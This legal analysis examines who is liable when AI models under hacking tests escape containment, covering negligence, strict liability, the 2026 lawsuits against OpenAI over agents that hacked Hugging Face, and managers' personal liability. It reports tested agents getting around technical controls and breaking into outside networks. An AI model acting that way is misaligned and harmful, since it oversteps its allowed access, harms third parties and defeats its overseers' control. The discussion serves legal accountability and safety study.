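The developer's duty of care to the freight firm looks like the easiest element of negligence to establish. California's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their own lack of ordinary care. The House of Lords reached a similar result in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970). Seven boys from a borstal, a prison for young offenders, were working on an island under three officers. The officers went to bed, and the boys escaped and damaged a yacht. The court held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owner a duty because such damage was a likely result of leaving the boys unsupervised. A developer that instructs a model to break into a network has done more to create the danger than the Home Office had.

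A bigger obstacle is that courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not follow from an injury to the claimant or damage to its property. After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, thousands of residents moved out for months. California's Supreme Court held in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) that local businesses could not recover the income they lost as a result.

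The model only copied the freight firm's records. If it had wiped the firm's servers, the firm could more easily claim property damage. As it is, the developer would argue that the cost of investigating the theft and compensating customers was a purely financial loss. The firm could reply that the court in the gas case was worried about claims from an unlimited number of people with indirect losses, whereas here the model entered the firm's own computers. The firm has the better argument, but it could still lose.

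### Whether the precaution was worth its cost

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand suggested a test for breach. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the loss if the accident happens. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. Most precautions only reduce a risk, so the comparison should be with the expected loss that the precaution removes:

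B < (P₀ − P₁) × L,

where P₀ is the probability without the precaution and P₁ the probability with it.

The research lead in the freight case put the chance of a break-in at about 4.9% and the loss at $2 million, which gives an expected loss of about $98,000. The costs in this table are invented, like the other figures in the case.

| Precaution | Cost | Chance of a break-in | Expected loss removed |
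|---|---|---|---|
| Test every connection and add a firewall | $20,000 | Falls from 4.9% to 0.05% | About $97,000 |
| Then pay a second team to repeat the test | $30,000 | Falls from 0.05% to 0.01% | About $800 |

Omitting the firewall and the first check was negligent by a wide margin. Omitting the second team was not, on these figures.

The developer might add the cost of delay. If the check postponed the release by three days and cost $150,000 in profit, the total burden would be $170,000, which is more than the check saved. But the $2 million estimate leaves out rare disasters. If one break-in in a hundred cost $1 billion, the average loss would be about $12 million, and the check would remove about $580,000 of expected loss. The answer depends heavily on a possibility nobody can price well. Courts seldom do this arithmetic. American judges usually ask juries what a reasonably careful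 person would have done, but lawyers on both sides would argue about the same quantities.

A developer may also say that it was as careful as its competitors. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and similar groups testified to Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts to restrain them. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri made a related point, saying the state appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*).

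Following industry practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution.

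### What the 2026 disclosures made foreseeable

A court judges negligence by what people could have known when they acted. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients were paralysed after spinal injections in 1947. Disinfectant had seeped into the anaesthetic through invisible cracks in its glass containers. Doctors did not generally know of that danger until 1951, so the English Court of Appeal found no negligence. A hospital that did the same thing in 1954 would have been negligent.

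The disclosures of July 2026 likewise made it harder for companies that commission hacking tests to claim they did not know the risks. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls when safeguards are inadequate. In October the White House ordered the leading companies to disclose known incidents immediately, which will make it even harder for later defendants to plead ignorance.

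OpenAI's position is worse than an ordinary company's would have been in the spring of 2026, because its staff had seen agents reach the internet in May. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and points out that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those general warnings prove little about whether a particular network was secure. The compromise of the package server on 26 June is much stronger evidence, because it happened in the same kind of test a few weeks before the attack.

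A break-in by a tested agent was a foreseeable kind of harm. That is enough to meet the foreseeability requirement, even if the company could not have foreseen the particular flaw that the agents would use. But a company is not automatically liable for every harm it could foresee. If the model had escaped through an unknown flaw after a proper check, the freight developer would have a good defence to a negligence claim.

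Under California's Evidence Code, a claimant cannot use repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent beforehand. This largely removes any worry developers may have that improving their controls will look like a confession. A claimant therefore cannot use the new controls that OpenAI announced in August to prove that its July tests were careless. However, a victim of another company's later test could still use them to help show which precautions were available by then.

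### The defence that the AI acted by itself

Even under traditional rules, the freight developer would have a weak argument if it conceded that it was careless but claimed that the model's own decision to attack a real company was the true cause of the loss. When a defendant's conduct is careless because something might intervene, that intervention does not break the chain of causation. For example, a dog owner who leaves the gate open is still responsible when the dog walks out.

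California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This would cover both the developer that supplied the model and the contractor that ran it.

AB 316 leaves the other defences in place. A defendant may still present evidence that it did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that somebody else was partly at fault. If a jury assigned 10% of the fault to the freight firm for its weak password, a $2 million award would fall to $1.8 million. AB 316 also creates no new right to sue, so the firm would still have to prove that people at the developer or the contractor were careless.

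### When the contractor made the mistake

Suppose the contractor's staff carelessly left the machine connected. In the United States, a client is generally not liable for the negligence of an independent contractor, meaning one that decides how to do the work. The usual justification is that the contractor controls the work, can insure against accidents and can include the cost in its price.

The rule protects the client only from liability for the contractor's carelessness. The developer's research lead failed to assign anyone to check the connection, and the developer asked for two hundred runs over a weekend. Those were the developer's own mistakes, so the freight firm could sue it for them even if the contractor had been careless too.

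American courts also recognise exceptions, such as holding a client liable if it chose a contractor carelessly and the contractor's incompetence caused the harm. A developer that hired the cheapest bidder without asking whether it had ever isolated a network could face such a claim. The claim would fail if the developer had examined the contractor's past work and found it good, even if the contractor then made a mistake.

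A client is also liable if it keeps control over part of the work and exercises that control carelessly. According to the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, a general right to stop work, inspect it and receive reports does not amount to retained control. The safest contracts, which have the developer watch the runs and keep the power to halt them, should therefore not by themselves create this liability. The developer takes on more liability when it directs how the evaluator does something. If it insists on its own network settings and they turn out to be wrong, it can hardly claim that the evaluator was an independent contractor.

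The exception for inherently dangerous work is probably the most important for hacking tests. A client is liable under it if the client orders work that it should know is dangerous without special precautions, and the contractor negligently fails to take them. Having an unguarded model attack a network probably qualifies, because the need for isolation is obvious beforehand and arises from the work itself. The exception does not cover carelessness unrelated to that danger, so if the contractor's engineer ran over a cyclist on the way to the office, only the contractor would have to pay.

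A developer therefore gains little legal protection by staying ignorant of what its evaluator does. It may well be liable anyway, and it loses its best chance of preventing the accident. But courts developed these exceptions mainly for physical harm, so the developer could again argue that the freight firm suffered only a financial loss.

### The client's own duty in England

English criminal law can hold the client liable more directly. In *R v Associated Octel* (1996), a chemical company hired a contractor to repair the lining of a tank during its plant's annual shutdown. One of the contractor's workers was inside the tank with an open bucket of acetone, a flammable solvent, when his lamp broke. The vapour caught fire, and he was badly burned. Prosecutors charged Octel under section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to conduct their "undertaking" so that,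 as far as is reasonably practicable, they do not expose people they don't employ to health or safety risks.

Octel argued that it had no control over how the contractor did the job, but the House of Lords upheld the conviction. Lord Hoffmann explained that the test was whether the repair was part of Octel's conduct of its own business, not whether Octel controlled the work. If it was, Octel itself had to take reasonably practicable precautions, which could include making proper arrangements with the contractor about how to do the work. Section 3 therefore gives the client a duty from the start, whereas under the American rule the client is immune unless an exception applies. Once prosecutors have proved the risk under section 3, the client must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

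Testing an unreleased model is close to the centre of an AI developer's business, but the freight test ran on the contractor's machines, and Lord Hoffmann thought that where the work took place would usually matter a great deal. For example, a firm that sends its curtains out for cleaning is not conducting its own undertaking at the cleaner's. The developer's case is different because it supplied the dangerous model and specified what to do with it, but a court might disagree.

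Section 3 would not help the freight firm in any case. It covers risks to health and safety, so the theft of customer records falls outside it, and it gives victims no right to compensation. It would matter more if a test involved dangerous biological material, or if a model could access a hospital's equipment.

### Liability without carelessness

Strict liability makes a defendant pay for harm even if nobody was careless. In the classic case, *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner hired apparently competent contractors to build a reservoir. They failed to seal some old mine shafts beneath it, and the water flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but he had to pay because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped.

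American courts apply a related rule to "abnormally dangerous activities" such as blasting. The *Restatement (Second)* lists six factors that courts weigh together to decide whether an activity qualifies.

| Factor | Hacking test of an unguarded model |
|---|---|
| High degree of risk to people, land or goods | Low for one isolated run, higher for thousands of runs; stolen data may not count |
| Likelihood that the harm will be great | Moderate for a freight firm, severe for a hospital or power grid |
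| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Disputed, and probably decisive |
| Not a matter of common usage | Favours strict liability, since few organisations run such tests |
| Unsuitable for the place where it happens | Favours strict liability if the machines connect to shared networks |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Favours the developer if the test will lead it to improve safeguards |

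The third factor mattered most in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990). A tank car leaked a toxic, flammable chemical in a railway yard near Chicago, and the yard's operator sued the company that had shipped it. The shipper was in roughly the position of a commissioner, because it had supplied a dangerous substance that others were handling. Judge Richard Posner refused to impose strict liability. He reasoned that such leaks came from carelessness, so the threat of a negligence claim was enough to prevent them.

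Anthropic's incidents with Irregular resemble the leaking tank car, because a competent check would have found the open connection. OpenAI's experience better supports strict liability. Its agents escaped again in July, soon after a repair, and once more in September. If even a careful company cannot contain its newest models on a connected network, running them there may be abnormally dangerous. The developer could answer that it can cut the connection altogether, which would make the risk avoidable and weaken the case for strict liability. But it would also be admitting that it chose to run the test on a connected network.

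A court would probably not impose strict liability for dangerous evaluations in general, and certainly not for one in which people only question a model and store its answers securely. The strongest case for strict liability is a large hacking test of a new model with some route to the internet. The newer *Restatement (Third)* omits value to the community from its main test, so a developer would lose an important argument against strict liability in a court that followed it. If strict liability did apply, the company that ordered the test could not avoid it by hiring a contractor.

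### Why hacking statutes fit badly

Reservoirs are relevant even though breaking into computers is a crime, because legislators wrote the hacking statutes for people who mean to break in. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers someone who *intentionally* accesses a computer without authorisation. Under section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, the offender must intend to secure access and know that it is unauthorised.

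The freight developer's staff intended the model to enter a fictional company's network, which they were entitled to attack, not the freight firm's. The model did pursue access to the firm, but it is not a legal person whose state of mind a court can simply attribute to its owner. AB 316 removes a defence but does not establish intent where no human had it. Although the federal act lets some victims sue for compensation, it expressly excludes claims about the negligent design of software.

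A claimant who cannot prove knowledge can try to prove wilful blindness, which American courts treat as equivalent. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court required that the defendant believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and took deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Neither carelessness nor recklessness is enough. The test would cover an executive who suspected that agents were attacking outsiders and told staff not to look at the logs, but not a manager who never thought of looking.

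A company's knowledge is easier to prove for tests it runs after an earlier attack. If it learns that its agents attacked strangers and restarts the test unchanged, it can hardly say that another attack was unintended in the ordinary sense. A defence lawyer would still distinguish accepting the risk of another attack from knowing that one will happen.

### The suits against OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. According to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), CNBC described the suit as apparently the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems.

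LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. It tries to meet the law's knowledge requirement in two ways. It claims that the agents themselves "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The claim about the agents is novel. The claim about employees depends on what OpenAI's staff understood in early July, which the company's published reports leave unclear.

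LASST also objects to choices made by whoever specified the tests. It criticises OpenAI for switching off the cyber safeguards and giving agents tasks they could not solve as intended. According to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*, LASST adds that OpenAI did not supervise the agents carefully once those safeguards were off.

The anti-hacking law lets the owners of the affected computers sue, but LASST is not one of them. LASST therefore relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a claimant challenge a business practice for breaking another law. A private claimant must have lost money or property because of the practice. LASST says it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the hack, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

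That theory has support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where the California Supreme Court held that an association could sue after spending staff time on countering an insurer's policy. OpenAI could respond that a group like LASST explains the dangers of new technology anyway, so the hack did not divert it from other work.

LASST wants an injunction to stop OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation, and from unfair practices that threaten the public with serious harm. It does not ask for damages, which a private claimant could not get under the Unfair Competition Law. The ban on knowing access might achieve little by itself, because OpenAI says it did not know. An order against dangerous testing practices would have more effect, provided the judge specified what OpenAI had to change.

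OpenAI called the hack "a serious incident" but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit". No ruling had been reported by mid-November 2026. Hugging Face, which has the most obvious claim, is not a party to the lawsuit and has reportedly chosen not to sue. Unless it does sue, courts may never decide whether OpenAI owed it compensation for the attack.

California's own suit, filed on 16 November, does not depend on diverted staff time, because the attorney general can enforce the Unfair Competition Law on the public's behalf. The state also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the rights of a whole community. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. OpenAI will presumably stress the value of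 testing in general, but because the state's argument is limited to unsafe testing, it only has to deny the value of testing without adequate containment.

The state wants an injunction, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI reported 80 losses of control. If a court counted each one as a violation by both named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. If it instead counted each of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, the penalty would be $3.5 million. Both sums are small for a company of OpenAI's size, so the injunction is the greater threat. No court has ruled on these allegations.

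On 12 November, four other nonprofits went much further and asked the same court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new models. National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants, seek halt to development* reports that they, too, base their case on the Unfair Competition Law and on having diverted resources from other work. A judge willing to regulate how one company runs its tests might well hesitate to grant such a broad order.

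### Proposals to change the law

Senator Hawley, who is investigating OpenAI, introduced the AI LEAD Act with Senator Dick Durbin in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue developers for harm from defective ones. Victims, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could bring claims.

The bill would help someone injured by a chatbot more than it would help the freight firm. Product liability developed around goods that manufacturers sell, and the model in a dangerous evaluation may never go on sale. The freight firm would have to argue that an unreleased model was already a product, and that it was defective even though it roughly followed its instructions. A reform aimed at tests would need to explicitly cover a developer's internal use of its models.

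Others want strict liability. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. He would also allow punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, because a company that caused a catastrophe could never pay for it. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the general idea won much more support in autumn 2026.

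*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), by the economist Steven Shavell, offers a good argument for strict liability. Courts deciding negligence cases consider how carefully someone acted, but seldom how often. A developer that takes reasonable care may therefore run ten thousand tests where one thousand would do, leaving strangers to bear the remaining risk of each. Under strict liability, the developer pays for any harm its tests cause, so it has a reason to limit how many it runs. Victims also no longer have to prove carelessness from logs that only the developer holds.

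Kahn notes that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into competing with their own customers. The second and third drawbacks apply mainly to released models, which other people use in ways the developer cannot control. They are weaker objections to strict liability for tests, because whoever orders a test decides whether it happens.

The more serious worry is that developers would run fewer tests. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the freight test would lead the developer to fix weaknesses that would otherwise cause $2 million of harm after release. Victims can rarely trace an attack to a particular model, so the developer may expect to pay for only 2% of that harm, which means the test saves it $40,000. Running the test on the unchecked network carries about $98,000 in expected liability, so a developer that cared only about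 money would skip it. The public would lose far more from the missing test than from the risk of a break-in.

The developer could instead check the connections and install a firewall before the test, which would add $20,000 in costs and leave about $1,000 in expected liability. The total of about $21,000 is less than the $40,000 the test saves, so the developer would still run it. In this example, strict liability deters only the careless version of the test. Negligence would have nearly the same effect, because a developer that had taken reasonable care would avoid only the remaining $1,000 in liability. The two rules differ much more when a large risk remains even with good containment, and in those cases it is less obvious that the developer should run the test.

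The careful test would stop being worthwhile for the developer if it expected to pay for less than about 1% of the harm from its released models. Making developers pay for more of that harm, or requiring the tests by law, would be better than weakening liability for test accidents, which would leave the freight firm subsidising the developer's research. A legal requirement would also deal with a developer that avoids testing because the results could later be used in court to prove it knew its model was dangerous.

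## When managers and supervisors are personally liable

If the freight firm wins damages from the developer, the vice-president who approved the test may lose nothing herself. She can be personally liable too, but seldom for her rank alone. Under different rules, her liability depends on what she ordered, what she had the power to prevent, or what she knew or should have asked about.

### Ordering or authorising a wrong

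An employee who carelessly injures someone is personally liable, even though the employer usually pays. A manager who directs the careless act is personally liable too. Limited liability protects a company's shareholders but doesn't protect people who do wrong on the company's behalf.

In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), California's Supreme Court let a woman sue the directors of her condominium association personally. They had ordered her to disconnect outdoor lights she had put up after a burglary, and an intruder then attacked her in her home. The court held that directors may be liable if they specifically authorised the harmful conduct, or if they knew or should have known of a hazard under their control and carelessly failed to act. The claimant must also show that a sensible person, knowing what the directors knew, would have acted differently.

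The vice-president specifically authorised the freight test, and the research lead designed it. But California courts have mostly limited this kind of personal liability to physical injuries. The theft of customer records is a financial loss, so the firm would find it harder to sue either of them than the developer.

English law requires a claimant to prove more when a director is accused of bringing about the company's wrong. In *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* (2024), a trade mark case, the UK Supreme Court held that, to be liable, the director must know the essential facts that make the act wrongful. A vice-president who honestly believed the network was closed would not have known the most important of those facts. She could still be liable for her own negligence if she owed the freight firm a duty of care.

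Victims seldom sue managers, because the company has more money. California employers must also generally reimburse employees for losses they incur by doing their jobs, so even a successful claim might cost a manager little.

People who help or encourage someone else's crime can be criminally liable as accessories. In the UK, an accessory must intend to assist or encourage the crime and know the facts that make it criminal (Krook 2026, *The AI Criminal Mastermind*). Nobody at the freight developer intended a break-in at a real company, so nobody there is liable as an accessory.

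Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, worry that an AI system's independence can shield the people behind it by obscuring what they foresaw or intended. They propose that courts examine the system's goals, its ability to predict consequences and its safety design as evidence of human choices. In the freight case, this evidence would point to the research lead, who set the goal and removed the safeguards. It would reveal less about the vice-president, whose decision left no trace in the model.

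### Having the power to prevent a violation

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine in American food and drug law, courts can convict a manager who neither took part in an offence nor knew about it. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a company that shipped mislabelled and adulterated drugs. The Court reasoned that the public cannot protect itself against such dangers, so the law may place the burden on people "standing in responsible relation to a public danger".

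In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court explained what that relation requires. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. In 1970 the FDA wrote to him about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse too, and the FDA wrote again. At a second inspection in March 1972, inspectors found improvements but also more contaminated food.

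Park testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and could not have done anything more constructive. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by a vote of six to three. Prosecutors had to prove that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. They did not have to prove that he knew he was doing wrong.

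A defendant can answer that he was powerless to prevent the violation. Delegation was a poor defence for Park because mostly the same people handled sanitation in both cities, and the Philadelphia letter had warned him that his system was failing. The dissenting judges agreed that the law punished a form of negligence, but objected that the trial judge had left the jury to decide what "responsible" meant, which amounted to telling it to convict Park if it thought him guilty.

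The penalties can be heavier than Park's. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail terms for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak, although they had not admitted knowing that the eggs were contaminated.

Courts have applied the responsible corporate officer doctrine under particular public welfare laws, and no such law makes an uncontained AI test an offence, so an AI developer's managers are not liable under it merely because their tests are dangerous. If Congress passed such a law, an executive could not defend herself by saying she had left containment to her staff, especially if an AI had escaped before. Her strongest defence would be that she lacked the power to order a containment check.

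### Consent, connivance or neglect

Under section 37 of Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, a director, manager or similar officer is guilty of the company's offence only if they consented to it or connived in it, or if it was attributable to their neglect. A serious case can now lead to up to two years in prison.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains in *Proceedings against director, manager, secretary or other similar officer* that consent and connivance both require knowledge and a decision based on it. Neglect can include failing to learn something the officer ought to have known.

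The Court of Appeal's *Regina v P* (2007) arose from the death of a six-year-old boy at a dock. He was riding on a forklift truck when it hit another truck that was carrying a loose reel of newspaper on top of two clamped ones. Prosecutors said reels were commonly carried this way there, and charged the managing director. The trial judge ruled that they must prove he knew the material facts. The Court of Appeal disagreed and held that it could be enough if the circumstances should have prompted him to check whether proper safety procedures were in place. The court ruled before trial, so it did not decide whether he was guilty.

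Job titles do not settle who counts as a manager. HSE cites a bookshop manager who won his appeal under a similar fire safety law because he only ran the shop from day to day. The court said the law was for people with "real authority" over company policy and "not meant to strike at underlings". By contrast, a Scottish council's director of roads could be convicted under section 37, although he was not a company director, because he had neglected to write a safety policy the council had told him to write.

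Managers of smaller organisations can be liable too. British Safety Council's *Directors in the dock* reports that a court fined a nursery manager £2,000 in 2022 after finding that a toddler's death was attributable to her neglect. Prosecutors can charge a manager alone because, under HSE's guidance, they only have to prove that the company committed an offence. The British Safety Council says instead that a court must first find the company guilty.

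### Superior responsibility

International criminal law has a well-developed rule for leaders who let their subordinates commit atrocities. Under Article 28 of the *Rome Statute*, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), a leader is liable only if they had effective control over the people who committed the crimes, knew enough about the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

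A military commander is responsible if he knew or should have known about the crimes. A civilian superior is responsible only if he knew about them or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. The civilian standard would protect a vice-president who received a misleading summary, and probably one who merely failed to ask questions.

The rule applies to AI tests only by analogy. Alessandra Spadaro, in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, argues that it requires a human superior, a human subordinate, and a crime for which a court could punish the subordinate. Controlling a weapon is different from controlling a subordinate. The model in the freight case is not a person, and the engineer who started it committed no crime, let alone one within the ICC's jurisdiction.

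The analogy is still useful for judging a manager who was far away when the harm occurred. In 2016 the ICC convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, of murder, rape and pillaging by troops he had sent to the Central African Republic, and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. An appeals panel reversed the conviction in 2018 by three votes to two. According to the ICC's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018), the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulty Bemba faced, as a "remote commander", in investigating the crimes. They had also blamed him for the poor results of inquiries he had ordered, although a commander is not necessarily at fault when others carry out his measures badly.

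The two dissenting judges thought the majority had accepted Bemba's excuses uncritically, because he could not point to any investigation he had attempted and found impossible. Amnesty International warns in *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* that treating remote commanders differently could help them avoid their duties.

A developer whose test runs on a contractor's machines is similarly remote. If the vice-president had ordered a competent check and the contractor had botched it, the majority's reasoning would support her. In the freight case she ordered no check, although she could have ordered one from a distance.

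Two objections to applying the rule to autonomous weapons also arise with AI tests. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a commander authorises an attack before the system carries it out, so he can claim not to have known what it would do. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) adds that commanders often lack the expertise to anticipate the system's behaviour, which makes it hard to say what they should have known. The vice-president could raise both objections about the model's choice of target. Neither accounts for her failure to ask whether the network was closed, because she could have asked that without predicting what the model would do.

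### Chernobyl

The 1986 disaster at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine began with a safety test. If the station lost outside electricity, its diesel generators would take up to about a minute to start. Engineers wanted to know whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until then.

The test was planned for the daytime on 25 April, but the regional grid needed the electricity and its controller asked the station to wait. The delay lasted about nine hours, so the night shift ran the test. The plan called for at least 700 megawatts of heat from the reactor. Its power fell almost to zero, and the staff could raise it only to about 200 megawatts before they went ahead. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer, was supervising in the control room. When the staff pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and explosions destroyed the reactor.

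In July 1987 a Soviet court convicted six men over the Chernobyl disaster. It sentenced the station's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, its chief engineer, Nikolai Fomin, and Dyatlov to ten years each in a labour camp. Unlike Dyatlov, Bryukhanov and Fomin had not been in the control room. Fomin had approved the test plan, but Bryukhanov reportedly did not know that the test was taking place. The court held Bryukhanov responsible for general safety at the station, and also convicted him of abusing his position after the explosion. The two operators most directly involved had died of radiation sickness before the trial.

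The Soviet government at first mainly blamed the operators for the Chernobyl accident, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers largely accepted its account in 1986. Their 1992 report, *INSAG-7*, put much more weight on the reactor's design. Parts of the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power as the rods entered the core, so the shutdown button could make a surge worse. Staff at another Soviet station had noticed this effect in 1983. The designers told other stations that they would correct the problem but did not do so before the accident, and the operators' instructions contained no adequate warning.

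*INSAG-7* criticised the staff for departing from the test plan and for running the reactor with too few control rods in the core. But nobody had explained to them how important the number of rods was for a safe shutdown, and the rules did not forbid running the reactor at such low power. Their instructors had not been told about the danger, so training could not have prepared the staff for it.

Fomin had the authority to demand a better plan, and his absence that night does not excuse his approval. The planners had treated the test as mainly an electrical matter and had not properly reviewed how it might affect the reactor. Someone who approves a hacking test as routine software testing could make the same mistake. Fomin's ignorance of the design fault is a better excuse, because the people who knew about it had not passed on a proper warning.

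A developer is in a position like the reactor designers' if it knows its model has often probed its surroundings but doesn't tell the contractor testing it. The Soviet court tried none of the designers. A trial in a one-party state is a poor guide to how courts should assign guilt, but this one shows that convicting managers can leave an important cause unexamined. The international advisers didn't correct their account until five years after the trial.

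### The death of Sheri Sangji

Sheharbano "Sheri" Sangji was a 23-year-old research assistant in Patrick Harran's chemistry laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). On 29 December 2008 she was using a syringe to transfer tert-butyllithium, a chemical that catches fire in air. The plunger came out, and the chemical set her clothes alight. She was not wearing a protective laboratory coat. She died of her burns 18 days later.

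California's workplace safety regulator fined UCLA $31,875, citing failures in training, protective clothing and the correction of known hazards. About two months before the fire, the university's inspectors had found people working in the laboratory without protective coats. Harran described Sangji as an experienced chemist, but the regulator found no record that she had been trained for this work.

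In December 2011 prosecutors charged Harran and the university's governing body with felonies. California's Labor Code covers employees who direct or control a workplace or another employee, so Harran could not avoid liability merely because the university was the employer. But prosecutors had to prove that a wilful violation of a safety standard caused the death.

The university settled in 2012. It accepted responsibility for conditions in the laboratory, promised to improve safety and funded a $500,000 scholarship in Sangji's name. Harran reached his own agreement in 2014, which required 800 hours of community service, a $10,000 payment to a burn centre and teaching work, but no guilty plea. A judge dismissed the charges in 2018, almost seven years after prosecutors filed them.

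Harran clearly had authority over the work, since he ran the laboratory and decided what it did. Whether he wilfully failed to ensure proper training and clothing was harder to determine, and the settlement meant that no court decided it. The inspection mattered because a supervisor who has been specifically warned can less easily call a later failure an oversight. Relying on Sangji's general experience also did not confirm that she could handle this chemical safely.

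A supervisor of hacking tests should be able to show that each operator has practised halting a run and knows what an escape looks like. An excellent network engineer may have neither the practice nor the knowledge. In the freight case, the contractor's managers had the main duty to train the engineer, but the developer should have told the managers what the model could do.

### The people in the freight case

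The theft of customer records is not a health and safety offence, so section 37 would not apply to the original case. The last column of this table therefore covers a hypothetical case in which the model broke into a British hospital and disabled equipment, injuring a patient, and in which the developer had committed an offence. The middle column is based on a hypothetical American law that applies the rule in *Park* to AI tests.

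| Person | Negligence claim over the stolen records | New law based on *Park* | Section 37, if a patient was injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research lead | Good evidence of carelessness, but the loss is financial | Probably liable, since the lead could have required a check | Liable for neglect only if senior enough to shape company policy |
| Vice-president | Depends on what the summary told her, and the loss is financial | Probably liable, since she could have refused or set a condition | Probably liable if the summary said that the safeguards were off |
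| Programme manager | Weak unless she knew what kind of test it was | Uncertain, since she controlled the dates and number of runs but not the network | Probably too junior |
| Contractor's engineer | His delay may not have caused the theft | Could argue that he lacked authority to halt the test | Too junior, though employees have a separate duty to take care |

The vice-president's liability varies most across the columns. A rule based on authority would make her liable even if her staff had hidden the danger, unless she could show that she had been powerless to prevent it. Under section 37, her liability would depend on whether something should have prompted her to enquire. The words "safeguards off" in a summary would be enough, but a summary describing the test as a routine software check might not be.

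The developer's chief executive is not in the table because he had no direct part in the test. Under a law based on *Park*, he might still be liable for keeping a system that let people approve such tests without evidence of containment. The case against him would be much stronger if an earlier test had escaped containment and someone had told him about it.

### Whether anyone has faced proceedings

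As of mid-November 2026, no individual appears to have been prosecuted or sued over a dangerous AI evaluation. The reported suits over that year's incidents are against companies, and LASST cites what OpenAI's staff knew only to support its claim against OpenAI. Senator Hawley's investigation and the Alabama attorney general's subpoena could produce evidence about individuals, but neither is a charge against anyone.

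The closest precedent is the fatal Uber road test of 2018. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging the company. The safety driver, the only person convicted, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The case involved testing a car on public roads rather than a model's dangerous abilities, but it suggests that managers can escape prosecution even when investigators find serious faults in how a company ran its tests.

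### Deterrence, scapegoats and unwilling approvers

Personal liability can deter managers when company liability does not, partly because a manager cannot pass a prison sentence on to her employer. A large developer may treat damages as a business expense, and an executive who skipped a check to save a week may have left before the company pays.

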